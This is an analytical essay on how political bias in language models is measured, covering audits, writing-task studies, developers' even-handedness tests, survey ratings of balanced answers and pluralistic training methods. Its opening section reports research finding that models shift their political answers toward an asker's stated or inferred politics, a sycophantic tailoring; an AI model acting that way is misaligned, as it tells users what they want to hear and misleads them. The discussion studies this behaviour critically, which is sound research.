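Many academic tests give models multiple-choice questionnaires designed for people, and the models usually come out on the left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tests whether the result depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from three political questionnaires and collected 30,990 responses. Some prompts contained only the question, while others began with a line such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

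The researchers took the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans and checked whether each model's response was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers in real surveys. When no asker was specified, the six models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. That range rose to 85–93% when the asker was a progressive Democrat and fell to 14–43% when the asker was a conservative Republican. In the latter case, every model was closer to Republicans on most questions.

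On Törnberg and Schimmel's measure of distance, models' answers shifted about eight times as far for a conservative asker as for a progressive one. They suspect that models treat an unidentified asker as left-leaning by default. When they asked the models to describe this unidentified person, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer the person wanted to hear on the 30 most divisive questions, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time for the unidentified asker, 87% for the progressive and 19% for the conservative.

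A more mundane explanation is that the models treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this may be part of the explanation but doubt that it is all of it. They point out that the models furthest to the left by default also moved furthest to the right (the correlation was 0.80), whereas they would expect a model with firm left-wing views to move less. But following the instruction could produce the same pattern, because a model that starts further left has further to go to reach the same conservative answer.

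Whichever explanation is right, the same model can give a Republican and a Democrat quite different answers once they mention their politics. An assistant that remembers past conversations may infer their politics without being told. A test that uses a single asker with no stated politics is therefore weak evidence of the answers either of them will get.

### Swedish writing tasks

People often ask assistants to write for them, and that writing can show a slant that a questionnaire would miss. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues studied this before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from popular online voter guides, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, policy briefs and social media captions. Each combination came in three versions, one calling the proposal a good idea, one calling it a bad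 idea and one doing neither.

Six models made 148,302 attempts at these tasks and produced 146,350 usable texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each text on a five-point scale from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it, or marked it as a refusal. The study came out before people had finished checking a sample of these labels.

In the version with no stated view, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok 4.3 did so on nine. Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral's model took similar positions to one another. Grok was more conservative than the rest on several questions about migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (for), it scored 1.22 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03.

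Chalmers University of Technology, which led the study, summed it up in a press release titled *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the study's measure can't easily distinguish a centrist from a model that has no consistent politics. Bruinsma and colleagues measured how far each model was from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals, using the voter guides' codes for the parties' positions, which are −2, −1, 1 or 2 and never 0. A model with no position on anything would score 0 throughout, so it would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The actual distances were also in that range, between 1.45 and 1.92. The Social Democrats were slightly closer to all six models than any other party was, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

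The supposedly neutral tasks also encouraged agreement. In the researchers' example, the model is asked to write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. That may be why no model opposed any of the 107 proposals in most of its texts. The five models other than Grok tended to support both a third legal gender (0.83) and repeal of the Gender Recognition Act (0.79), although the two proposals are politically opposed. Grok leaned against the first (−0.46) and strongly for the second (1.92). On gender, the other models therefore look more agreeable than moderate, while Grok was consistently conservative.

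Even Grok's texts vary a lot around their average. On a third legal gender, it wrote 12 texts in favor, 25 neutral and 37 against, and refused three times. Two people who made slightly different requests could form opposite impressions of its politics.

### OpenAI's five faults

OpenAI included emotionally charged questions in its test to see how its models behave when objectivity is hardest. For example, one question on immigration includes the accusation that the United States is funding a racist militarisation of the border, and another includes the claim that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded each reply for the five faults and scored it from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI also wrote example answers showing the objectivity it wanted, and used them to check and refine the grading.

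In October 2025 OpenAI reported political bias scores as high as 0.138 for its o3 model and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The newer GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI's own example answers also scored above zero. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. When they were biased, they usually voiced political opinions as their own, covered one side more fully, or amplified the user's emotional language. They rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view.

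OpenAI found that models' replies were further from objectivity after strongly liberal questions than after strongly conservative ones. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models shifted most for conservative askers. These results are compatible because OpenAI measured where replies ended up, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far they moved. The models moved only a little for a progressive asker but ended up siding with Democrats on about nine questions in ten. They moved a long way for a conservative asker, which brought some of them fairly close to an even split.

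OpenAI also applied its grading to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. The figure is low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's own site touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If a similar share of ChatGPT's responses is political, 0.01% of all responses would equal about one in 575 political ones. That is still uncommon, but the estimate depends on OpenAI's definition of bias, which the people who saw slant in its models weren't using.

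### Anthropic's traits and paired requests

Anthropic has used character training since early 2024. One of the written traits is that nobody could tell from the model's answers whether it is conservative or liberal. Another is respect for both traditional and progressive values, and a third is that it isn't the model's place to push people to challenge their own views. The first trait depends on how people perceive the model, so Anthropic could test it by showing people conversations and asking them to guess the model's politics.

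Another trait is that the model does not produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". This is in tension with the even-handedness test, which includes requests for persuasive essays and gives a model a lower score if it engages with only one of two opposing requests. A model could satisfy both by writing moderate essays for either side, but much depends on how it interprets "unduly".

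The test's 1,350 pairs of opposing requests cover nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes, analysis and questions about the model's opinions. For example, one user might ask for an essay in favour of legal abortion and another for one against it. A Claude model compares the two replies and judges whether they are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader separately records whether replies acknowledge opposing views and whether they refuse the request.

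Anthropic published these even-handedness scores in November 2025:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while Gemini and GPT-5 ran without any. Anthropic had found that system prompts can appreciably change the score.

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs they both graded and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was only 85%. Anthropic correctly concludes that the models were more consistent than people, but graders that agree can still make the same mistakes. The 8% disagreement rate between Sonnet and GPT-5 is also larger than the gap between the top four models, so the order of those four means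 little.

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The user would probably have noticed that failure.

Scores have risen since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the improvement came from funny stories with a political point and from requests to persuade the user of something. Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%. Fable 5.1 did about as well as other recent Claude models when given the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own site, which asks for even-handedness. Training therefore seems to produce some of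 the even-handedness that once required a prompt, which helps businesses that write their own prompts.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site also tested Sonnet and Haiku on 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own, and a grader from outside Anthropic passed 34 to 36 of them. This is encouraging, but even 36 passes out of 36 would be compatible with a failure rate of about 8%.

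A model that scores 99% would fail only about 14 of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs. The test can still detect when a model gets worse, but it is little help in telling which of the best models is more even-handed. It's also unclear whether people would notice the difference between 95% and 99%.

### Why Grok did well on one test and badly on another

Anthropic gave Grok 4 a score of 96%, while Hall's respondents judged a Grok model the most left-leaning. These may not be the same model. Anthropic tested Grok 4 with extended reasoning and xAI's system prompt. Hall doesn't say which version his respondents judged or how the researchers set it up. It could well have been Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. But xAI has changed Grok's instructions abruptly, so even the same version might answer differently a few weeks later.

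Even with the same model and settings, both results could be right, because the tests measure different things:

| | What the model gets | Who judges | What counts as slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | A direct question on a contested topic | Members of the public | Readers see a lean to one side |
| Törnberg and Schimmel | Multiple-choice questions | A comparison with survey data | Answers are closer to one party's supporters |
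| Bruinsma and colleagues | Writing tasks on policy proposals | Gemini 2.5 Flash | The text supports or opposes a proposal |
| OpenAI | Neutral, slanted and charged questions | GPT-5 thinking | The reply has one of five faults |
| Anthropic | Pairs of opposing requests | A Claude model | One reply is better than the other |

An assistant could write equally good essays for and against legal abortion on request, but say yes when asked directly whether abortion should be legal. It would do well on Anthropic's essay requests because it gives both sides the same help. Hall's respondents would see only the direct answer and would call it slanted. Anthropic also includes some questions about the model's opinions, but these are one of nine kinds of task, and the grader mainly checks for equal depth and engagement.

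The Swedish study suggests that Grok 4.3 behaves much like this imaginary assistant, though on the conservative side. When a task called a proposal a good idea, Grok argued for it 93% of the time, and when a task called it a bad idea, Grok argued against it 97% of the time. Both figures are close to Claude's. But when the task didn't say which side to take, Grok's ranking of the proposals by how strongly it supported them was the least like the other models'. The American result comes from an earlier version of Grok and a different country, so the Swedish study doesn't explain it directly, but it shows that a model can score well on arguing either side when asked and still have a clear slant when it isn't told which side to take.

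Measured bias also depends on who judges the answers. Hall reports that language models' grades for political bias often differ from Americans' judgements of the same text. He also objects to companies grading themselves, because a model may not detect a bias that it shares and the public has little reason to trust the result. Using a rival's model as the grader, as Anthropic did in its check, gives the public more reason to trust the result. It helps less with detecting shared bias, since Americans thought that nearly all the leading models leaned the same way.

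The two methods sometimes agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on Anthropic's test, and people judged Gemini the most neutral in both rounds of the survey. But with so few models in common, one match and one mismatch can't show whether the scores are related.

### Whether a score predicts acceptance

To find out, researchers would need an automated grader and members of opposing factions to judge the same answers. Stray and colleagues have collected human judgments of this kind on 20 issues. Anthropic's test would be difficult to match with human judgments because its grader compares two replies side by side, whereas a user normally sees only the reply to her own request. People could judge either single replies or pairs, but only judgments of single replies would show how users react in practice.

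The score would be more convincing if people on both sides found higher-scoring answers to the same question about abortion fairer than lower-scoring ones. Comparing averages for whole models wouldn't be enough, because scores and fairness ratings could match across a handful of models by chance, or because the more capable models are better at everything. Researchers should also check that the score works on models and topics they didn't use to design it.

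Studies of whether an assistant's score predicts approval would have to report each faction separately. Suppose a developer raises its assistant's score from 90% to 99%, and approval rises from 0.6 to 0.8 among supporters of legal abortion but falls from 0.6 to 0.5 among opponents. If the two groups are the same size, average approval rises, so the score appears to predict approval even though the assistant has become less acceptable to opponents.

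An experiment would be better still. A developer could randomly assign people to the old or new version of an assistant for several weeks, without telling them which they had, and see whether people on both sides trusted and used the higher-scoring one more. The neutrality instruction in the survey by Westwood and colleagues was a small step in this direction, but respondents read a few answers and didn't use the models themselves.

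Tests of slant should use questions that resemble real ones. In Anthropic's sample of 250,000 conversations, people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations. They more often asked for information that would help them decide, such as where a candidate stands on an issue. An assistant could stay neutral about abortion and still lose people's trust by describing their candidate's position on it unfairly. The tests should also use recent models. The answers that Americans judged in 2025 came from models well behind Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

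Finally, studies should tell some raters which company made the assistant they are judging. Westwood and colleagues hid the models' names, which is the right way to measure slant in the text, but users know which assistant they are using. The Republicans on X who prefer to check claims with Grok are choosing the assistant whose answers Americans judged furthest left, at least in 2025. If a brand can outweigh the text this much, a company could make an assistant that scores perfectly on even-handedness but that one faction still won't use.

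## Whether opponents approve of the same answers

The best-known reason to doubt that opponents will approve of the same answer is the hostile media effect, the tendency of committed partisans to see balanced coverage as biased against their side. In the first demonstration, reported in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network television coverage of a 1982 massacre in Beirut, in which Lebanese militiamen killed civilians in two refugee camps. Reporters were asking how far Israel was responsible.

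Sixty-eight of the students were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had neutral or mixed feelings. They rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. Pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7. Both groups expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against their own side.

Vallone and colleagues identified two causes. First, partisans compare coverage with what they believe to be true, so someone who thinks the facts overwhelmingly favour her side will regard an even split as unfair, even if she agrees that it is even. Second, partisans perceive or remember the content differently. Pro-Israeli students reported that 16% of the references to Israel were favourable and 57% unfavourable, while pro-Arab students reported 42% favourable and 26% unfavourable. Both causes seem to matter, because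 the groups still disagreed about bias after the researchers adjusted for these different impressions.

An opponent of abortion might object to a balanced answer on the subject for either of two reasons. She might accept that both sides get equal space but object that killing doesn't deserve a defence. Or she might think that most of the answer defended abortion. A developer could answer the second complaint by showing that the text gives both sides equal space, but could satisfy the first only by giving up balance.

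The effect depends on how much people care. In earlier pilot studies, run after the 1980 election, Vallone and colleagues asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate articles about the race. They found no general tendency to see hostile bias, but few of those supporters felt strongly about either candidate. In the Beirut study, the students who said they knew most about the conflict saw the most bias against their own side. A 2011 meta-analysis of 34 studies found a moderate average effect, which was larger among people more involved in the issue but also appeared among those less involved.

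None of this shows that partisans will reject a balanced answer, because they can think it leans slightly against them and still find it good enough to use. The hostile media effect also poorly explains how Americans judge AI. In the survey by Westwood and colleagues, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The effect would have led Democrats to see a rightward lean, although it may not apply if the answers really did lean left.

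### Ratings of answers on 20 issues

Stray and colleagues tested AI answers and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and deportation, and took ten questions on each, nearly all from Reddit posts. Some were neutral and others strongly favoured or opposed a policy. Each of the 200 questions got eight answers, 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, which were an argument for each side and a balanced answer.

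GPT-5.4 wrote the balanced answer by condensing the two arguments into paragraphs of the same length. It added an opening that acknowledged several perspectives and a closing that described the trade-offs without taking a side, all within 150 words. The researchers varied which side came first and had the model try again if one side's paragraph took up more lines than the other's.

The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and read one randomly chosen answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated how far they agreed with seven statements about each answer, including "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. To combine the issues, Stray and colleagues labelled one side of each as conservative and the other as liberal. A participant who thought abortion should be illegal in most cases counted as conservative on abortion,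 whatever party she supported.

| Type of answer | Approval score, conservative side | Approval score, liberal side | Issues where it was on the Pareto frontier | Issues where it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
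| Gemini's default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Llama's default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |

Balanced answers scored almost the same with both sides. On 12 of the 20 issues, the balanced answer had the smallest gap between the two sides' scores of any answer on the frontier, so maximum equal approval selects it. On the other eight, it selects a default answer from Claude, Gemini or GPT, so a strict format with one paragraph per side isn't always the best choice.

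An assistant could also treat the factions equally by arguing the conservative case half the time and the liberal case the other half. Its average score would be (0.74 + 0.47)/2, or about 0.61, with conservatives and (0.48 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.62, with liberals. Balanced answers score about 0.075 higher with both factions, so the frontier bulges outwards between the two one-sided answers. One reason is that people didn't much mind the other side's argument, which they rated just under 0.5 on average, close to "neither agree nor disagree".

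Each side rated balanced answers about 0.06 lower than arguments for its own position. Liberals rated GPT's default answers 0.72, nearly as high as arguments for their own side. Replacing those defaults with balanced answers would lower liberals' approval by only 0.03 and raise conservatives' approval by 0.08.

Grok's default answers were even-handed on average, but on 19 of the 20 issues, some other type of answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. The balance also varied widely by issue. Liberals liked Grok's answers better than conservatives did on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives liked them better on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

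### Signs of the hostile media effect

One of the seven statements was "This AI response is biased against my view." After reading a balanced answer, both sides on average leaned towards disagreeing with it. Agreement that the answer was fair was at most about 2% lower for balanced answers than for arguments that took the participant's side. This is encouraging, but it also means people thought an argument for their own side was about as fair as an answer that presented both. For many participants, "fair" may have meant little more than "acceptable to me".

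The hostile media effect is easier to see among the few people who disliked balanced answers. About 4% of readers gave these answers an average rating of 0.25 or less across the seven statements. Stray and colleagues used a language model to sort these readers' comments, and it classified 45% as complaints that the answer was one-sided, even though the two sides had paragraphs of equal length. Those complaints came from only about 2% of everyone who read a balanced answer.

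The effect was much stronger in the Beirut study, perhaps because its participants held stronger views. Vallone and colleagues deliberately recruited members of pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations. Stray and colleagues asked ordinary survey-takers to pick one of two positions and didn't ask how strongly they held it, so each side included people with only a mild preference. The format may also have mattered. Stray and colleagues' participants rated a 150-word answer while it was still on the screen, whereas half an hour of television is easy to misremember.

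### Abortion, the police and charged questions

Hate speech and school vouchers each had a type of answer that scored 0.70 with both liberals and conservatives. Satisfying both sides was harder on abortion and healthcare. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for arguments against abortion. On shifting money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower for balanced answers than for arguments in favour.

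Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to including the other side's case at all, since every balanced answer had the same structure. If they are right, better writing will help only a little. But the losses don't amount to rejection, because they are measured against an argument written to please the side giving the score. On every issue, including abortion, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

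Charged questions also lowered approval, especially of default answers. One Reddit user asked whether immigration officers could arrest a neighbour who had slammed a door in the user's face while speaking Spanish. Criticising the question will annoy some readers, and simply answering it will annoy others. Models may also lower approval further by adapting to the person asking. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief. A charged question usually reveals one. The instructions given to GPT-5.4 for the balanced answers prevented this narrowing by requiring both sides' arguments.

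The participants hadn't written these questions, however. An opponent of deportation who reads the reply about the neighbour may want the assistant to rebuke the person who asked, while that person presumably wants something else. Approval among people who ask charged questions themselves could therefore be higher or lower than the survey suggests.

### What a score of 0.60 means

An approval score is an average rating, not the share of a faction that approves. A score of 0.60 lies between "neither agree nor disagree" (0.5) and "agree" (0.75). The share who approve could be anything from 20% (if they strongly agree and everyone else neither agrees nor disagrees) to 80% (if they agree and everyone else strongly disagrees). The balanced answers averaged 0.68 with conservatives, so the share of conservatives who approve could be anything from 36% to 91%.

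Other figures suggest that many people were lukewarm. Of the people who read a balanced answer, 42% gave it an average of at least 0.75 across all seven statements, 4% gave it 0.25 or below, and more than half were in between. The statements about trusting the AI and using it in future come closest to measuring acceptance. People who approved of an answer were more likely to agree with these two statements, but overall the two got less agreement than the statement about approval.

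Results for single issues are also quite uncertain. Each type of answer got roughly 93 ratings per issue from each side. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, each side's score has a margin of error of about 0.06, so a true score of 0.57 could easily come out above 0.60. Picking the best of eight types makes such an overestimate more likely. The 93 ratings were also spread over ten texts, one for each question, so each text got only about nine ratings from each side. The survey is therefore better evidence about which kinds of answer work than about any particular answer. The averages over all 20 issues are much more reliable because each side's average uses about 1,860 ratings.

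The participants were Americans who take paid surveys on the website Prolific. Conservatives were harder to find, so Stray and colleagues raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to recruit more of them. People who avoid such surveys may trust AI less. Participants also never learned the model's name or compared a balanced answer with an argument for their own side. Doing either could have changed their ratings.

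A shared assistant is easier to imagine because most participants took the conservative side on some of their four issues and the liberal side on others. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had fairly little to do with the main divide between liberals and conservatives. Two people who disagree about abortion may well agree about unions, so they won't necessarily judge everything an assistant writes in opposite ways.

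### More than two viewpoints

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 1,208 Americans, who were each given three of 60 questions. Participants wrote a short statement of their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. Instead of deciding in advance what the sides were, the researchers used an algorithm to group people who had voted alike. On whether to restrict guns further or protect broad gun rights, it found six viewpoints, the largest held by about 61% of participants.

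An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint give the answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the average share of viewpoints its answers cover. The score therefore tests for Overton pluralism, the ideal of presenting every reasonable view in one answer. The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the score to only 0.69.

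These results look much worse than those of Stray and colleagues, but the standard is higher. A rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 corresponds to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the balanced answers, which averaged 0.68 and 0.69, would usually fall below that standard with both sides. The comparison is rough because one survey asked about approval and the other about representation. There were also about six viewpoints per question instead of two, and it is hard to represent six groups well in one short answer.

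A higher score on this test doesn't necessarily mean higher approval. Stray and colleagues point out that adding a viewpoint always improves the score but also makes the answer longer and may annoy people who don't share that viewpoint. For instance, some supporters of legal abortion would probably think less of an answer that included the case for prosecuting women who have abortions.

Seeming neutral may also conflict with covering many views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores for viewpoint coverage with the slant that respondents perceived in Westwood and colleagues' study. Models that seemed less slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints. A vague answer can seem neutral because it leaves out whatever a partisan would recognise as her own position. But the correlation (−0.41) is based on only seven models, too few to rule out chance.

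To make such tests cheaper, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the 15 most political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the resulting scores and the human ones. That figure overstates the method's accuracy, because each calculation replaced the human ratings for one model and kept them for the other seven. The agreement is weaker when all eight predicted scores are compared with the human scores. For example, Gemini's predictions put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people's ratings put it seventh.

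### Rewritten headlines

*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested whether a language model could make one side's writing more acceptable to the other, using opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. In the first experiment, 179 Republicans read ten headlines that other conservatives had rated as particularly untrustworthy. Some headlines appeared in their original form, and in others a model had replaced emotive words with milder ones. The milder words had no effect on whether participants trusted a headline, thought it told the whole story or would consider its perspective.

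In the second experiment, the model changed how each headline framed its issue. Conservatives' ratings rose on all three measures, and liberals didn't turn against the new versions. At least some of the distrust was therefore a reaction to the text, which a writer can change. Since one side's ratings rose without an apparent loss of approval from the other, the original headlines can't have been on the Pareto frontier.

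The lesson from headlines may carry over to answers about abortion. The choice between "fetus" and "unborn child" may matter less than how an answer frames the case against abortion. Opponents of abortion will probably prefer an answer that begins with the moral status of the fetus to one that treats their view as a religious preference.

Feroz and Kunst also had six OpenAI models simulate the participants. The simulated conservatives responded clearly to the milder words, which had no effect on real conservatives. In the second experiment, three of the models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to the reframed headlines. Stray and colleagues have suggested automating their own survey with simulated respondents, after checking them against the human ratings. These errors suggest that the check would have to cover new kinds of answer as well as those people have already rated.

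### A voter guide

Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with a chatbot during the 2024 election. The chatbot drew on nonpartisan data from Ballotpedia, an online reference work on American elections. Among 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, those who used the chatbot rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. They also reported less partisan hostility and chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than people who used their preferred source of election information. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) adds a national survey in which many American adults were open to using AI for voter information, though concerns about accuracy and bias remained.

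This experiment comes closer to measuring acceptance than ratings of single answers do, because people judged a tool they had used for a real decision. But the tool's task was easier than discussing abortion itself. Both sides can check a candidate's recorded position on abortion, but whether abortion should be legal can't be settled by looking it up. An average rating across all voters could also hide a gap between Republicans and Democrats.

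### A more decisive test

A better survey would include people for whom the hostile media effect should be strongest, such as members of campaign groups on both sides of the abortion debate, and would ask everyone how strongly they hold their views. It would report what share of each faction finds an answer fair enough to use. Researchers would use one set of raters to pick the most promising answer on each issue and another set to test it, so that a lucky score in the first round couldn't inflate the result.

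Researchers would also randomly show some participants the assistant's name, and others an argument for their own side next to the balanced answer. If approval fell sharply in either group, we would know that the high scores depended on participants not seeing the name or the one-sided argument.

The number of people needed is manageable. Estimating a share of about 60% to within five percentage points takes roughly 370 people on each side. For one answer on each of 20 issues, that means about 14,800 ratings, which 3,700 people could provide by rating four answers each. That is half as many people as took part in the survey by Stray and colleagues. Testing every combination of name and comparison would take four times as many people. It would be harder to recruit that many committed campaigners, so researchers might ask them only about abortion and a few other difficult issues. Repeating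 the survey in a country with several large parties would show whether the result depends on America's two-party politics.

Suppose the researchers decide in advance that an answer passes if at least 60% of the campaigners on each side find it fair enough to use. If an answer about abortion passed even when the campaigners could see the assistant's name and an argument for their own side, that would be strong evidence that committed opponents can approve of the same answer. If every answer failed, including ones that campaigners from both sides had helped to write, those campaigners probably couldn't agree on an answer about abortion, though the much larger number of people with milder views still might.

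## Training methods for groups that disagree

A developer whose raters disagree doesn't have to average their choices. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three other aims. An assistant has Overton pluralism if it presents the full range of reasonable answers to a question. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An assistant has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully take on whichever perspective a user chooses, and distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as people in a particular population would.

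Suppose 60% of a country's people support legal abortion, 40% oppose it, and a user asks an assistant whether it should be legal. With Overton pluralism, the assistant would present both cases and the positions in between. With steerable pluralism, it would argue for whichever side the user picked. With distributional pluralism, it would argue for legal abortion in about 60% of conversations and against it in the rest.

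Only the Overton answer gives both factions the same text, so it is the only one both could approve of at once. Both might also accept a steerable assistant that argued each side equally well, but it would still need a default answer for people who don't pick a side. Distributional pluralism suits simulated opinion polls, a use Sorensen and colleagues suggest, better than conversation, where an opponent of abortion would get an essay against her own view six times in ten.

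Overton pluralism has the familiar problem of deciding which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The second test could count a popular falsehood as reasonable. They recognise the risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support each view has.

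The aims can also conflict. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of models' and Americans' answers to survey questions, where 0 means the distributions match. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance rose from 0.37 before alignment training to 0.53 afterwards. A larger distance makes a model worse at simulating a population, but an assistant that gave everyone the same balanced answer would also score badly.

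### Protecting the less satisfied group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train a separate reward model for each group of raters, without needing to know in advance who belongs to which group. They start with two reward models, assign each rater to the one that better predicts her choices, retrain each model on its own raters, and repeat until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of training the assistant, they find which group's reward model gives the assistant's current answers the lowest average score, and adjust the assistant to raise that score.

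In the earlier 60/40 example, each side valued its own essay at 1, the balanced answer at 0.8 and the other side's essay at 0. The lower of the two sides' values is 0.8 for the balanced answer and 0 for either essay, so MaxMin-RLHF picks the balanced answer. It would do the same if opponents of abortion were only 10% of raters.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on non-political tasks. In one experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. Those preferences are compatible, but the essay on abortion that one side likes most is the one the other side likes least.

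In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters with different tastes in answers. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. On one pair of groups, an assistant trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the starting model 58% of the time by one group's standards and 56% by the other's. Ordinary training produced win rates of 56% and 45% with the ten-to-one data, and 56% and 53% with equal numbers of raters from each group. The test had only 50 prompts, so MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over balancing the raters was one or two prompts.

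Chakraborty and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for training with a single reward model. There is a minimum gap between the assistant a group gets and the one it would get from training for that group alone, and this gap grows as the group becomes smaller and more distinctive. A large gap doesn't rule out acceptance, though, because a faction can accept an assistant that isn't its ideal one.

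A harder problem is deciding which group is worst off. We can infer only differences in reward from people's choices between answers, so adding 1 to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the predicted choices, but it can change which answer MaxMin-RLHF picks. If we add 1 to all the opponents' rewards in the 60/40 example, the supporters' essay scores 1 with both groups, while the balanced answer scores 1.8 with opponents and 0.8 with supporters. MaxMin-RLHF then picks the essay because its lowest score is higher. Asking people for ratings on a fixed scale, as Stray and colleagues did, would largely solve this problem.

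The method also takes a lot of compute, because it needs several reward models. *MPO* (2025) proposes an alternative that takes less, and says that balancing competing objectives also makes training unstable.

### Matching the population's views

Other methods are designed to preserve the proportions in which people disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of weighted reward models. The set is calibrated if, for any two answers, the models that score one higher have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. In the 60/40 example, a set would be perfectly calibrated if it had one model with the supporters' ranking and a weight of 0.6 and another with the opponents' ranking and a weight of 0.4.

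The developer needs to know only how raters split on each pair, not who they are. The first reward model learns to predict the splits, and each later one learns to correct the error that remains. The developer then trains one version of the assistant on each reward model. The developer can show users all the versions' answers, merge them into one, let users choose a version, or pick one at random according to the weights.

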